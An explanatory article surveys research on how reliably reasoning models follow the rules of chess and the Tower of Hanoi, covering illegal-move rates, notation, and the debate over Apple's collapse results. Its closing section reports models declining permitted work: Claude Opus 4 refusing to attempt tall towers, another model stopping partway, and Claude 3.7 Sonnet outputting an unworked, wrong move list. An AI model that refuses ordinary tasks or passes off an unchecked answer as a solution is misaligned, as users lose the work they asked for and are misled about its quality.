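# Do reasoning models reliably follow explicit rules? Evidence from chess and the Tower of Hanoi

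## What does it take to follow an explicit rule?

An explicit rule is stated in words or symbols and determines, for every case it covers, whether an action is allowed. The rules of chess are explicit, and so are the three rules of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from peg to peg. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can recite both sets of rules, but researchers who asked them to play have found that they sometimes make forbidden moves. Reasoning models do this too, although they should be better able than other language models to check a move before making it. This has some importance outside games, because people also write rules that AI systems have to obey.

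A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, mostly by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that end in a correct result. Early examples were OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek-R1 and the "thinking" versions of Claude and Gemini. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) call such models "large reasoning models" in *The Illusion of Thinking*. The models read and write text in tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. Reasoning effort is the setting that governs how much a model writes before answering, though Shojaee and colleagues also use the phrase for the number of tokens it writes. In autumn 2025, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for single chess moves at moderate effort, as they report in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026).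 For each move, it used about 3,400 tokens on average in well-known opening positions and about 17,000, or some fifty pages of text, on boards where software had placed the pieces at random.

### A knight that may not move

Many tests of language models at chess describe the position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), a single line of text. Here is one with only four pieces on the board:

`4r1k1/8/8/8/8/8/4N3/4K3 w - - 0 1`

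The long first field describes the board row by row, from the eighth rank (Black's side) down to the first, with a slash between ranks. Each rank runs from the a-file on the left to the h-file on the right. Digits count empty squares, capital letters stand for White's pieces and lowercase letters for Black's. So `4r1k1` means four empty squares, a black rook on e8, an empty square, the black king on g8 and another empty square. Five empty ranks follow. Then `4N3` puts a white knight on e2 (N, because K stands for the king) and `4K3` puts the white king on e1.

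The short fields at the end complete the position. The `w` means White is to move. The first hyphen means neither side may castle, and the second means no pawn can be captured en passant. Both facts depend on earlier moves, so a picture of the board cannot show them. The `0` counts the turns since the last capture or pawn move, and the `1` is the number of the current move.

Chess moves can be written in different notations. Standard algebraic notation (SAN) gives the piece and the square where it lands, so a knight move from e2 to c3 is Nc3. Chess programs use UCI (Universal Chess Interface) notation, which gives the start and end squares, so the same move is e2c3.

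Nc3 is illegal in this position, even though it fits the way a knight moves. A knight moves two squares in one direction and one at a right angle to it, which would let it reach c1, c3, d4, f4, g1 and g3 from e2, all of them empty. But chess also forbids any move that leaves the mover's own king in check, that is, under attack. The knight is the only piece between the rook on e8 and the white king on e1, so moving it to c3 would expose the king to the rook. The other five knight moves are illegal for the same reason, since each would take the knight off the e-file. Players call such a piece pinned. White's only four legal moves are king moves to d1, d2, f1 and f2.

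If the rook stood one square to the left, on d8, Nc3 would be legal. The first rank listed in the FEN would change from `4r1k1` to `3r2k1`, and the rest of the line would stay the same.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The puzzle has three pegs and some number n of disks, all of different sizes. At the start every disk sits on one peg, the largest at the bottom, and the solver has to bring the whole stack to another peg under three rules:

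1. Move only one disk at a time.
2. Take only the top disk of a peg.
3. Never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

The standard solution is recursive, meaning that it solves the puzzle by solving smaller versions of it. To move n disks from the starting peg to the target, the solver moves the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target, and then moves the n − 1 smaller disks on top of it. Moving the smaller stack is itself a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with one fewer disk, so the same procedure applies, down to a single disk, which takes one move. The larger disks never get in the way, because any smaller disk may rest on them.

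Write T(n) for the number of moves this takes. The recipe gives

T(1) = 1 and T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1.

Adding 1 to both sides of the second equation gives T(n) + 1 = 2(T(n − 1) + 1). So T(n) + 1 is 2 for one disk and doubles with each additional disk. It therefore equals 2^n, which means T(n) = 2^n − 1.

No shorter solution exists. The largest disk must move at least once, and it can move only when no other disk is on its peg and the peg it moves to is empty, so all n − 1 smaller disks must be on the third peg. Getting them there takes at least as many moves as solving the puzzle with n − 1 disks. After the largest disk's last move, the smaller disks are again together on one peg, and moving them to the target takes at least that many moves again.

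With three disks, the formula gives seven moves. The table numbers the disks from 1 (smallest) to 3 (largest) and the pegs from 0 to 2, as Shojaee and colleagues do in their prompts. It lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top.

| Move | Disk | From → to | Peg 0 | Peg 1 | Peg 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 3, 2, 1 | empty | empty |
| 1 | 1 | 0 → 2 | 3, 2 | empty | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 → 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
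| 3 | 1 | 2 → 1 | 3 | 2, 1 | empty |
| 4 | 3 | 0 → 2 | empty | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 → 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 → 2 | 1 | empty | 3, 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 → 2 | empty | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

Eight disks need 255 moves, ten need 1,023 and twelve need 4,095. Extra pegs would reduce the number of moves but require a different procedure.

### Why researchers use these two games

In both chess and the Tower of Hanoi, a program can determine whether a move broke a rule. Pleiss and colleagues checked every chess move with python-chess, an open-source library. Shojaee and colleagues wrote a simulator for the Tower of Hanoi that replays a model's list of moves from the start. At each move, it checks that the pegs exist, that the starting peg holds a disk, that the disk being moved is on top, and that it does not land on a smaller one. The simulator also records where the first error occurs.

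Unlike most other tests, chess lets experimenters make the positions as strange as they like while the rules stay the same. Pleiss and colleagues point out that checking whether a move is legal takes no strategic judgement and is no harder in principle on a random board than in a famous opening. They argue that someone who has mastered the rules should slow down on a strange board but follow the rules just as reliably. They cite a 2023 experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which experts and novices had to detect checks on a board. Both groups erred less than 1% of the time, whether the board showed the usual symbols or unfamiliar letters, although the letters slowed them down. That task was simplified, and Pleiss and colleagues did not test people on the positions from their own study, so it is still only an expectation that people would follow the rules as reliably on random boards.

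The Tower of Hanoi tests a different part of rule-following. It has three short rules and at most three legal moves at a time, but the solver has to make hundreds of correct moves in a row.

### Five abilities that look like one

"Following the rule" bundles together several things that a solver might do well or badly.

| Ability | Chess | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the rule | Say that no move may leave one's own king in check | Say that no disk may rest on a smaller one |
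| Judging a given action | Is Nc3 legal in the position above? | May disk 2 move while disk 1 lies on it? |
| Knowing the current state | Where do the pieces stand after these five moves? | Which disk is on top of each peg after move 4? |
| Producing an action that obeys the rule | Name a legal move for White | Name a legal next move |
| Doing so for many steps | Play a whole game without an illegal move | Write out all 255 moves for eight disks |

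Some benchmarks already make similar distinctions. *Are Large Vision Language Models Good Game Players?* (2025) has separate tasks for perceiving a board, answering questions about it and choosing a valid move.

A solver can state a rule and still fail to apply it. Someone can recite the rule about the king and still judge Nc3 legal after checking only how knights move, without thinking to trace the line from e8. In *LongPuzzleBench*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play visual puzzles through screenshots and mouse actions, and asked them at intervals to state the rules. Giving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a card with the rules raised the share it stated correctly from 43% to 88%, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50% to 60%. In 7 of the 16 sessions where the agent could state every rule by the end, it still left levels unsolved. However, in the games that Zhang and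 colleagues examined most closely, the agents tended to go wrong by making legal moves that used up room they would need later or led back to earlier positions. The results therefore show that agents can state rules without planning well with them, but are much weaker evidence about whether agents obey them.

Judging a move correctly also requires knowing the current position. In the three-disk solution, moving disk 2 from peg 1 to peg 2 is correct as move 6 but illegal as move 5, because disk 1 still lies on top of it. A solver who understands the rules perfectly but loses count by one will break them. Keeping a correct record of the position as moves change it is called state tracking. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested it in isolation in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*. They gave models a chess position in FEN and one to five legal moves, then asked for the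 resulting FEN. Every model they tried did poorly, but none was a reasoning model. The task also requires writing the final FEN without error, so a wrong answer may come from a mistake in either the writing or the tracking.

A solver that has the full position still has to find a legal move. In the knight example, ten moves match how the pieces move and do not land on a white piece (six by the knight, four by the king), but six of the ten are illegal. A solver that checked only those two things would go wrong more often than not. Pleiss and colleagues show a real case from a random board on which White is in check. At minimal reasoning effort, GPT-5 answered with a knight capture that leaves the king in check. At moderate effort, it found a legal move. The prompt contained the full FEN and a warning that an illegal move would count as a failure. But a FEN does not record whether a king is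 in check, so the solver has to work that out from the letters and digits.

A model can produce legal moves without being able to state the rules. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a small network only on chess positions and the moves a strong engine preferred in them. It cannot produce language, yet on 1,000 puzzles with combinations of pieces absent from its training data, such as three white queens, its first move was legal 99.6% of the time. A pinned piece was on the board in 342 cases, and all four illegal moves were by a pinned piece. One was a queen move that would have been checkmate if it had not exposed Black's own king to White's queen. On these puzzles, the network always followed the rules for how each piece moves but exposed its own king in four cases, which shows that a model can meet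 the first requirement without always meeting the second. The network is a chess specialist, not a reasoning model, so the result doesn't show how a general model handles either requirement.

A longer task is harder to complete without a mistake, even if the solver understands the rules equally well. A solver that gets each move right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, completes the seven moves for three disks 93% of the time and the 255 moves for eight disks about 8% of the time. Real models may not err at a constant rate, but they have also done worse on taller towers. Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and a limit of 64,000 tokens. It solved five-disk towers (31 moves) almost every time and began to fail at around eight disks.

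### Illegal, weak, long or garbled

A model can disappoint in a game without breaking any of its rules, and test scores do not always keep the cases apart.

A chess move can be legal but bad. Researchers use a chess engine to measure how much worse a move makes the player's position, in centipawns (hundredths of the value of a pawn). The move that GPT-5 found at moderate effort in the check example was legal, but it lost 992 centipawns and in effect the game. Pleiss and colleagues count every illegal move as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, the same as getting checkmated, so their average loss mixes bad play with rule-breaking. They also report averages for the legal moves alone. On random boards, GPT-5 at minimal effort lost an average of 838 centipawns per move with illegal moves included and 537 without them.

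In the Tower of Hanoi, the counterpart of weak play in chess is a solution with needless moves. If disk 1 goes from peg 0 to peg 1 and only then to peg 2, the three-disk solution takes eight moves instead of seven, all of them legal. Shojaee and colleagues accept such solutions but reject a list of legal moves that stops short of the target, so low accuracy in their tests does not by itself show that a model often made illegal moves. A solver can always return to an earlier position, because any legal move in this puzzle can be reversed.

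Badly formatted answers are the biggest problem when comparing figures, because Shojaee and colleagues filter them out before the analysis, whereas Pleiss and colleagues count them as illegal moves. The choice hardly matters for most models in the chess study, because fewer than 1% of their answers were badly formatted. For Claude Opus 4.6, tested in March 2026 with extended thinking off, the share was 14.4%. Most of these answers hit the limit of 1,024 output tokens after the model began to reason in plain text, although the prompt had asked for only a structured answer. Leaving out the answers that hit the limit lowers the model's rate of illegal moves on random boards from 72.0% to 54.3%, though the remaining positions are no longer a random sample. The instruction the model failed to follow was about the form of the answer and had nothing to do with chess.

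The notation can also hide an error. Put a second white knight on b1 in the example position, and the answer Nc3 becomes legal, because the b1 knight can move there even though the e2 knight is pinned. Software will read Nc3 as a move by the b1 knight even if the model's reasoning was about the knight on e2. The answer e2c3 would have exposed the mistake. Pleiss and colleagues asked for each move in both notations and scored both, and the main pattern of their results was the same.

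## How often do reasoning models make illegal chess moves?

Published rates of illegal moves range from 0% to 72%, depending mostly on how unusual the position is, how much the model writes before it moves, and whether the prompt lists the legal moves. The highest rates come from reasoning models with their reasoning turned down or off.

### Familiar, nearby and unfamiliar positions

Pleiss and colleagues wanted to separate recall from rule-following. A model might play a legal move in a famous opening because it applied the rules, or because thousands of games in its training data continue that way. AI companies rarely disclose their training data, so the researchers estimated how familiar a position was from how often strong players had reached it. They built three sets of 500 positions.

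The familiar positions come from the Lichess Masters database, which holds more than 2.7 million games played since 1952 by people with an international rating of at least 2,200. A program searched outwards from the starting position, keeping every position that had occurred in at least 1,000 games, until it had 500 positions from well-studied openings.

To create the nearby positions, software played ten random legal moves for each side from the initial position. The researchers threw out any position that appeared in the database. The remaining boards still look like the early stage of a game, with nearly all the pieces present, but no recorded master game contains them.

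A program made the unfamiliar positions by putting the two kings on random squares, then placing up to ten more randomly drawn pieces for each side on random empty squares. Neither side could have more than eight pawns or more than one queen, and the side that had just moved could not be in check. The program also rejected checkmates, stalemates and any position already in the database. Many of the remaining positions could never arise in a real game.

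The prompt gave the position in FEN and asked for the best move with a short justification. Models had one attempt and no list of legal moves. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT models in September and October 2025, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. The table gives the percentage of positions on which each model failed to produce a legal move.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Familiar | Nearby | Unfamiliar |
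|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | no such setting | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | no such setting | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5 | minimal | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5 | moderate | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | minimal | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | extended thinking off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The GPT rows use moves written in UCI notation, and the other two rows use standard algebraic notation. Across all three sets, GPT-5 at minimal effort failed on 33.8% of positions in algebraic notation and 29.7% in UCI, so small gaps between companies mean little. Claude's badly formatted answers also count as failures. Of the 201 that hit the token limit, 200 were on unfamiliar boards, so the format problem inflates the 72.0% but barely affects the other two figures in that row.

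Only one row in the table is for a model with substantial room to reason. The 72.0% for Claude and the 51.6% for Gemini are rates for reasoning models doing about as little reasoning as their settings allow. GPT-5 is the only model that Pleiss and colleagues tested at two levels of effort. On unfamiliar boards, moving from minimal to moderate effort cut its failure rate from 65.0% to 12.4%. By comparison, the fifteen months of development between GPT-4o and GPT-5 lowered the rate only from 67.6% to 65.0% when GPT-5 ran at minimal effort.

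Even so, 12.4% is 62 of 500 boards. The study did not test GPT-5 at high effort, or Claude and Gemini at higher reasoning settings. Its newest model dates from February 2026, and the other chess studies discussed below tested older models, so none of these rates describes the models of late 2026.

### Half of the strange boards had a king in check

Randomly placed pieces attack kings far more often than pieces in an opening do. The side to move was in check in 54.0% of the unfamiliar positions, compared with 3.4% of the nearby ones and 0.4% of the familiar ones. A player in check must move the king to safety, capture the attacker or block the line of attack, and any other move is illegal. A solver that overlooks attacks on its king would therefore be more likely to make illegal moves on the unfamiliar boards, apart from any effect of their strangeness.

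At moderate effort, GPT-5 gave an illegal move on 21.9% of the unfamiliar boards where it was in check (about 59 of 270) and on 0.9% of those where it was not (about two of 230). Nearly all of its remaining failures on unfamiliar boards involved not noticing a check or not answering it properly. This problem is much narrower than one would guess from the overall rate, although answering a check is a basic rule of chess.

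Models that reasoned less also had trouble on boards without a check. GPT-4o made illegal moves on 32.7% of these boards when they were nearby and 51.7% when they were unfamiliar. Pleiss and colleagues found that every model made illegal moves more often on unfamiliar boards, though for GPT-5 at moderate effort the increase was only two boards.

The comparison between familiar and nearby positions may be more informative. The failure rate rose from 3.0% in familiar positions to 21.0% in nearby ones for GPT-5 at minimal effort, and from 2.2% to 17.0% for Claude. Checks were rare in both sets, and almost all the pieces were still on the board, so checks cannot explain much of the increase. The sets still differ in other ways, such as pawn structure and the average number of legal moves (26 in familiar positions, 31 in nearby ones). Pleiss and colleagues concede that they could not vary familiarity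 while holding everything else fixed, and they doubt that anyone could, because a position unlike those in human games has to look different in some way. They claim only an association between familiarity and legality.

### Would people do better?

Strange boards are hard for people too. Research going back to Chase and Simon (1973) has found that skilled players see a board in chunks, familiar groups of pieces that they recognise at a glance. A random board contains few such groups, so a strong player loses much of the advantage of experience.

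Pleiss and colleagues accept this objection for the quality of moves but not for their legality. Finding a good move on a strange board may be harder for anyone, so without human results they do not treat the models' weak play as firm evidence of a special defect. They argue, however, that someone who can't rely on familiar patterns can still check a move against the rules one step at a time, more slowly but just as reliably.

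GPT-5 at moderate effort used more tokens per move as the boards became less familiar. On nearby boards it used about 11,800 tokens per move, more than three times as many as on familiar boards, and made no illegal moves. This fits the argument that a competent rule-follower should slow down on less familiar boards but still play legally. On unfamiliar boards, the extra tokens were not enough to prevent illegal moves.

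No person has played these positions, which weakens the comparison between people and models. If people made illegal moves on 1% of the unfamiliar boards, the contrast with GPT-5 at moderate effort would stand. If they did so on 10%, most of that contrast would disappear, though the 50% to 70% failure rates at low effort would still be much higher than the human rate. The human rate would probably depend on whether the people were beginners or club players, how much time they had, and whether they saw a board or had to read FEN like the models. Pleiss and colleagues recommend a human study on their positions. Their argument gives good reason to expect a gap between people and models, but nobody has yet measured its size.

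### What a list of legal moves changes

A prompt can also list every legal move, so that the model doesn't have to check the rules itself. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested models with and without such a list on 1,000 positions from games on its own platform, where language models mostly play one another. Some runs tested blindfold play, replacing the FEN with the moves played so far, presented as a conversation, so that the model had to work out the position itself.

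The table shows the percentage of answers that did not contain a legal move. All six models date from 2025. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran without thinking. The reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer and the others up to 4,096.

| Model | FEN and list | FEN, no list | Past moves and list | Past moves, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 13.1% |
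| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 0.2% | 9.3% | 2.2% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.6% | 14.5% | 1.3% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 17.5% | 5.3% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.5% | 28.4% | 3.2% | 27.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.4% | 31.6% | 1.8% | 22.7% |

When given the FEN and the list of legal moves, all four reasoning models failed less than 1% of the time. But a model that has the list can copy an entry without knowing how a knight moves or what a pin is. The low failure rate shows that the models can follow an instruction to choose from a list, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they can apply the rules of chess.

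Without the list, failure rates varied widely among the reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 failed on 2.0% of positions and DeepSeek-R1 on 17.5%, although both had the same token limit. Reasoning training evidently doesn't guarantee a particular rate of legal moves, even in positions that came up in play.

The pattern reversed in blindfold play without a list. DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao, a model from ByteDance, failed on more than half of the positions, about twice as often as GPT-4.1. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that these two reasoning models tried to reconstruct the board from the record of moves and often made mistakes. GPT-4.1 mostly skipped the reconstruction and continued from the last move in the conversation. Such guesses can easily be legal, so GPT-4.1's lower failure rate doesn't show that it understood the position better.

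Conversation length supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek-R1's conversations averaged 72 turns before a legal answer and 112 before an illegal one. For GPT-4.1, the average was 94 turns in both cases. A model that tries to replay the game has more chances to make a mistake as the game gets longer, while the length doesn't affect a model that looks only at the last few moves.

Past moves make much less difference when the model also has the FEN. In a separate check without a list of legal moves, GPT-4.1 gave a legal move 68.4% of the time with the FEN alone. Adding the past moves in UCI notation raised this to 70.2%, and adding them in the format that chess databases use for whole games raised it to 75.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest the database format helped because the model had seen more of it in training.

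Training aimed at chess can change the rate much more. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on chess discussions and on good moves from their platform. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct formatting, legal moves and strong moves. Given the FEN without a list of legal moves, the model gave a legal move 9.8% of the time before this training and 87.6% afterward. The test positions came from the same kind of games as much of the training material, so the result doesn't show how well the trained model would handle randomly scattered pieces.

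### Whole games and second chances

How reliably a model appears to follow the rules of chess can depend heavily on whether it may retry illegal moves. Suppose each attempt at a move has an independent 10% chance of being illegal. If one illegal attempt loses the game, the model gets through a 40-move game only about 1.5% of the time (0.9^40). If it gets three attempts at each move, it fails a move only when all three are illegal, which has a probability of 0.1³ = 0.001, and it gets through 40 moves about 96% of the time.

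In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) tested language models under conditions about as forgiving as they could make them. Each model played against a program that chose legal moves at random. On each turn, the model could use three commands: show the board, list the legal moves, or make a move. It received no record of earlier moves. It had up to ten exchanges to make its move, and three attempts in each exchange to give a valid command. A model that ran out of either lost the game. Otherwise, play continued to a normal result, with a draw after 100 moves by each side.

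Forty-four models played 30 games each under these rules. The 29 non-reasoning models lost an average of 71.9% of their games because they failed to follow the instructions, compared with 24.4% for the 15 reasoning models. More than ten other models lost every game, often for the same reason. The percentages are shares of games, not moves, and they include games lost because a model wrote a nonexistent command or kept asking for the board without moving, as well as games lost through illegal moves.

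The averages cover a wide range. Among the reasoning models, o3 lost no games through instruction errors at low or medium effort. It won 90% of its games at low effort and all of them at medium. But o3-mini at low effort lost 36.7% of its games this way, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 60.0%. Some non-reasoning models were also very reliable. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o lost no games through instruction errors, but it rarely managed to checkmate its random opponent and drew 90% of its games.

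Kolasani and colleagues also tested two models at low effort, xAI's Grok 3 Mini and OpenAI's o4-mini, without the command that lists legal moves. They counted a win as one point and a draw as half. Grok's score fell from 61.7% to 36.7%, while o4-mini's rose from 73.3% to 86.7%. With only 30 games per setting, chance can easily shift a score by about nine points, so the rise for o4-mini is doubtful and the fall for Grok is more likely to be real.

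If the rise is real, having to use several commands may explain it. Grok and o4-mini both did better when the prompt gave them the board and the legal moves and left them with a single command for making a move, scoring 71.7% and 96.7% respectively. They seem to have lost some games because they had trouble handling several commands, which has nothing to do with the rules of chess.

ChessArena's results for its own games separate illegal moves from answers that the software could not read. Players receive the FEN and the last ten moves, and after a failed answer they can retry up to five times before they forfeit. Without a list of legal moves, 1.6% of o3's attempts were illegal moves and 51.1% were unreadable. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 9.2% and 38.5%. Pleiss and colleagues would count both kinds as failures, giving o3 a failure rate of 52.7%, which would mislead most readers about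 its grasp of the rules. Liu and colleagues note that the reasoning models often fixed their format on a later attempt.

Retries prevented fewer forfeits than the arithmetic above suggests. Doubao, playing from the FEN without a list, failed on 25.6% of its attempts for either reason. If those failures were independent, five in a row would occur in about 4% of games of the length it played, but it forfeited 9 of its 36 games. Its failures must have clustered, probably because a model that fails in a position once tends to fail there again. Gemini 2.5 Pro forfeited 11 of 28 games without a list. With a list, neither model forfeited any games, though Doubao played 60 and Gemini only 18.

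Illegal moves were more common on crowded boards. Across all players in ChessArena, 5.5% of attempts were illegal when the board held 24 or more pieces, and 1.6% when it held 12 or fewer. Part of this difference may come from selection, since weak models tend to forfeit before they reach an endgame. The unfamiliar random positions used by Pleiss and colleagues held at most 22 pieces, fewer than almost any opening, so a larger number of pieces does not explain the models' failures on them.

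### Knowing the moves and choosing one

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) asks models questions about chess positions instead of having them play. Its section on basic rules has 1,100 questions. Some ask for every legal move of one piece or of a whole side, others for the pieces giving check, and others for the position that results from a series of moves. An answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly, so a list that omits one of 30 legal moves is wrong.

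GPT-5 at medium effort got 97% of these questions right. They are a more demanding test than naming a single legal move, though the category also includes simple tasks such as listing the pieces on the board. The positions came from online puzzles and broadcast games, so they were far more ordinary than randomly scattered pieces. The result is consistent with GPT-5's clean record on familiar and nearby positions at moderate effort. Wen and colleagues examined the model's wrong answers across the whole benchmark. In some, it had put a piece on the wrong square or invented one, and in others it had the position right but misjudged what was legal.

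Liu and colleagues ran a smaller test of the same kind, with 200 questions that name a square and ask which piece stands there and where it can legally go. Of the moves Doubao listed, 99.9% were legal, and it found 99.9% of the legal moves. Yet the same model failed to give a legal move in 9.3% of positions when it had to choose one itself without a list of legal moves. Liu and colleagues think choosing a move is harder because it means checking pieces all over the board, which leaves more room for error. The questions were also easier because in 28% of them the square was empty or held a piece of the side whose turn it was not, so the correct answer was that there were no legal moves.

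Following the rules doesn't make a model good at chess. GPT-5 correctly answered only 40% of ChessQA's questions about which side is better and by how much, where guessing would get 20%. Game results don't show how often a model tries illegal moves, either. Kaggle's Game Arena, a platform on which language models play each other, scores them by the outcome of their games, and a model can win despite attempting illegal moves if the rules let it try again.

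ChessArena's results show that a model can almost always give legal moves and still fail most chess puzzles. A model solves a puzzle only if it finds every move of the solution. When the prompt listed the legal moves, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all gave legal moves more than 99% of the time on the 1,000 game positions, but o3 solved 55.6% of 1,008 puzzles, Gemini 14.0% and DeepSeek-R1 8.4%. Without the list, Gemini's failures to give a legal move rose from 0.6% to 14.5%, yet it solved more of the puzzles (19.9%). Perhaps, when given the list, Gemini picked a plausible move from it instead of analysing the position.

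## Why did reasoning models fail on tall Towers of Hanoi?

One short procedure solves a Tower of Hanoi of any height, but the reasoning models of early 2025 began to fail at seven or eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported this in June 2025 and suggested that such models might be meeting fundamental barriers to general reasoning. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, made a similar argument in The Guardian, citing the failures on tall towers. Other researchers replied within days that the test was at fault, arguing that the models had run out of room for the answer, had declined to write out thousands of moves one by one, or had made the occasional errors expected in any long copying task.

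### What the Apple researchers did

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with closely related models that do not reason. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and they compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same underlying model. They also tested o3-mini at medium and high effort and a smaller model derived from R1. Each model had 25 attempts at each tower height, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

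The prompt contained the three rules and a worked example with three disks. In the example, `[1, 0, 2]` means that disk 1 moves from peg 0 to peg 2. The models had to give a complete list of moves in this form, both in their answer and for any solution they considered while thinking. They could not run code, and nobody told them when a move was wrong. An attempt succeeded only if every move was legal and the whole tower ended up on peg 2.

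Shojaee and colleagues published most of their results as charts, with few exact figures. The reasoning models still solved more than half of the towers that take about 100 moves (six disks take 63 and seven take 127). R1 succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks and in almost none at nine. With enough disks, every reasoning model's success rate fell to near zero. The success rates of models without reasoning fell at fewer disks, but on the smallest towers these models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens.

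As the towers grew, the models at first wrote more reasoning. Near the height at which their accuracy collapsed, they unexpectedly began to write less, although most were far from their token limit. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took the drop as evidence of a limit on how far this kind of reasoning can scale.

The researchers then extracted every candidate solution from Claude's thinking and ran it through their simulator. With up to four disks, Claude often found a correct solution early and then kept thinking. In one transcript with two disks, it found the three-move solution at once and went through it six more times, partly because it suspected a typo in the description of the goal. With five to seven disks, later candidates were correct slightly more often than earlier ones. With eight or more, almost none were correct at any stage.

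The researchers have since revised the paper, and a version appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. They dropped towers of more than 12 disks because of doubts that the answers would fit. They also added replies to their critics, runs without random sampling, and a second puzzle for the test in which the models receive the algorithm. The NeurIPS version has results for one more pair of models, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. The main finding about the Tower of Hanoi did not change.

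One correction concerned another of the paper's puzzles, River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. The original paper included instances with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, which cannot be solved under the rules. The revised paper leaves out those instances. The mistake does not affect the Tower of Hanoi results, because that puzzle has a solution at every height.

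### Did the answers fit?

The best-known reply was Opus and Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. "C. Opus" is Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, which wrote part of the text, and Alex Lawsen was then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. They argued that the models had run out of tokens. In the version dated 10 June 2025, they assumed five tokens per move and an answer that repeats the whole sequence at every step. The length of the answer for n disks then grows with the square of the number of moves:

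T(n) ≈ 5(2^n − 1)^2.

From this they calculated that 64,000 tokens would allow towers of at most seven or eight disks, about where the accuracy collapsed.

The calculation is wrong in two ways. The prompt asks for the full list once per solution, not once per move, so the length grows with the number of moves, not its square. The formula also does not give the limits that Opus and Lawsen quote. Seven disks would take 5 × 127² = 80,645 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens would allow at most six. Eight disks would take 325,125 tokens, yet R1 solved some eight-disk towers within the 64,000-token limit.

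A later version of the comment uses an estimate of about ten tokens per move, so the total grows in proportion to the number of moves. That raises the limit to 12 or 13 disks, but by the comment's own account the models failed with fewer. According to the news site The Decoder, Lawsen has since said that the comment was a joke full of errors and never a genuine rebuttal. Many people had already taken it seriously by then.

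Whether space was a problem depends on how many tokens a complete list of moves takes. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) estimate about eight tokens per move, including brackets and commas. The table shows the length of one complete list at eight and at ten tokens per move.

| Disks | Moves | At 8 tokens per move | At 10 tokens per move |
|---|---|---|---|
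| 8 | 255 | 2,040 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 8,184 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 32,760 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 65,528 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 262,136 | 327,670 |

The list of moves for eight disks takes up at most 4% of the 64,000-token limit, so a model could write it several times while thinking and still have plenty of room. The list for ten disks also fits, even after the 10,000 to 20,000 tokens of thinking that Khan and colleagues estimate for moderately hard puzzles. But if the model writes the list for twelve disks once while thinking and again as its answer, the two copies take at least 65,520 tokens, which is over the limit.

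Khan and colleagues correctly say that a collapse at around 13 disks is mathematically inevitable. But they also claim that this matches the failures in the Apple paper, which began with five or six fewer disks.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks for Deterministic Games* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on towers of up to eight disks with a limit of only 30,000 tokens. No answer reached the limit, but the success rate still fell to near zero as the towers grew, with or without thinking enabled.

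In their reply to critics, Shojaee and colleagues add that the first error usually comes long before the end of the list of moves. With eight disks it came at around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten disks at around move 100 of 1,023. A model that ran out of space would have produced a list that was correct until it broke off.

### Did the models give up?

A model can also cut its work short before it reaches any limit. In a LessWrong post, *Beware general claims about "generalizable reasoning"* (2025), Lawrence Chan describes rerunning the Hanoi test and reading the answers. From nine disks upwards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working through them. When Chan asked Claude Opus 4 in the chatbot app, it regularly refused to try. Opus and Lawsen cite a similar answer,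 posted by a Twitter user, in which a model stopped partway and explained that it wanted to avoid making the answer too long.

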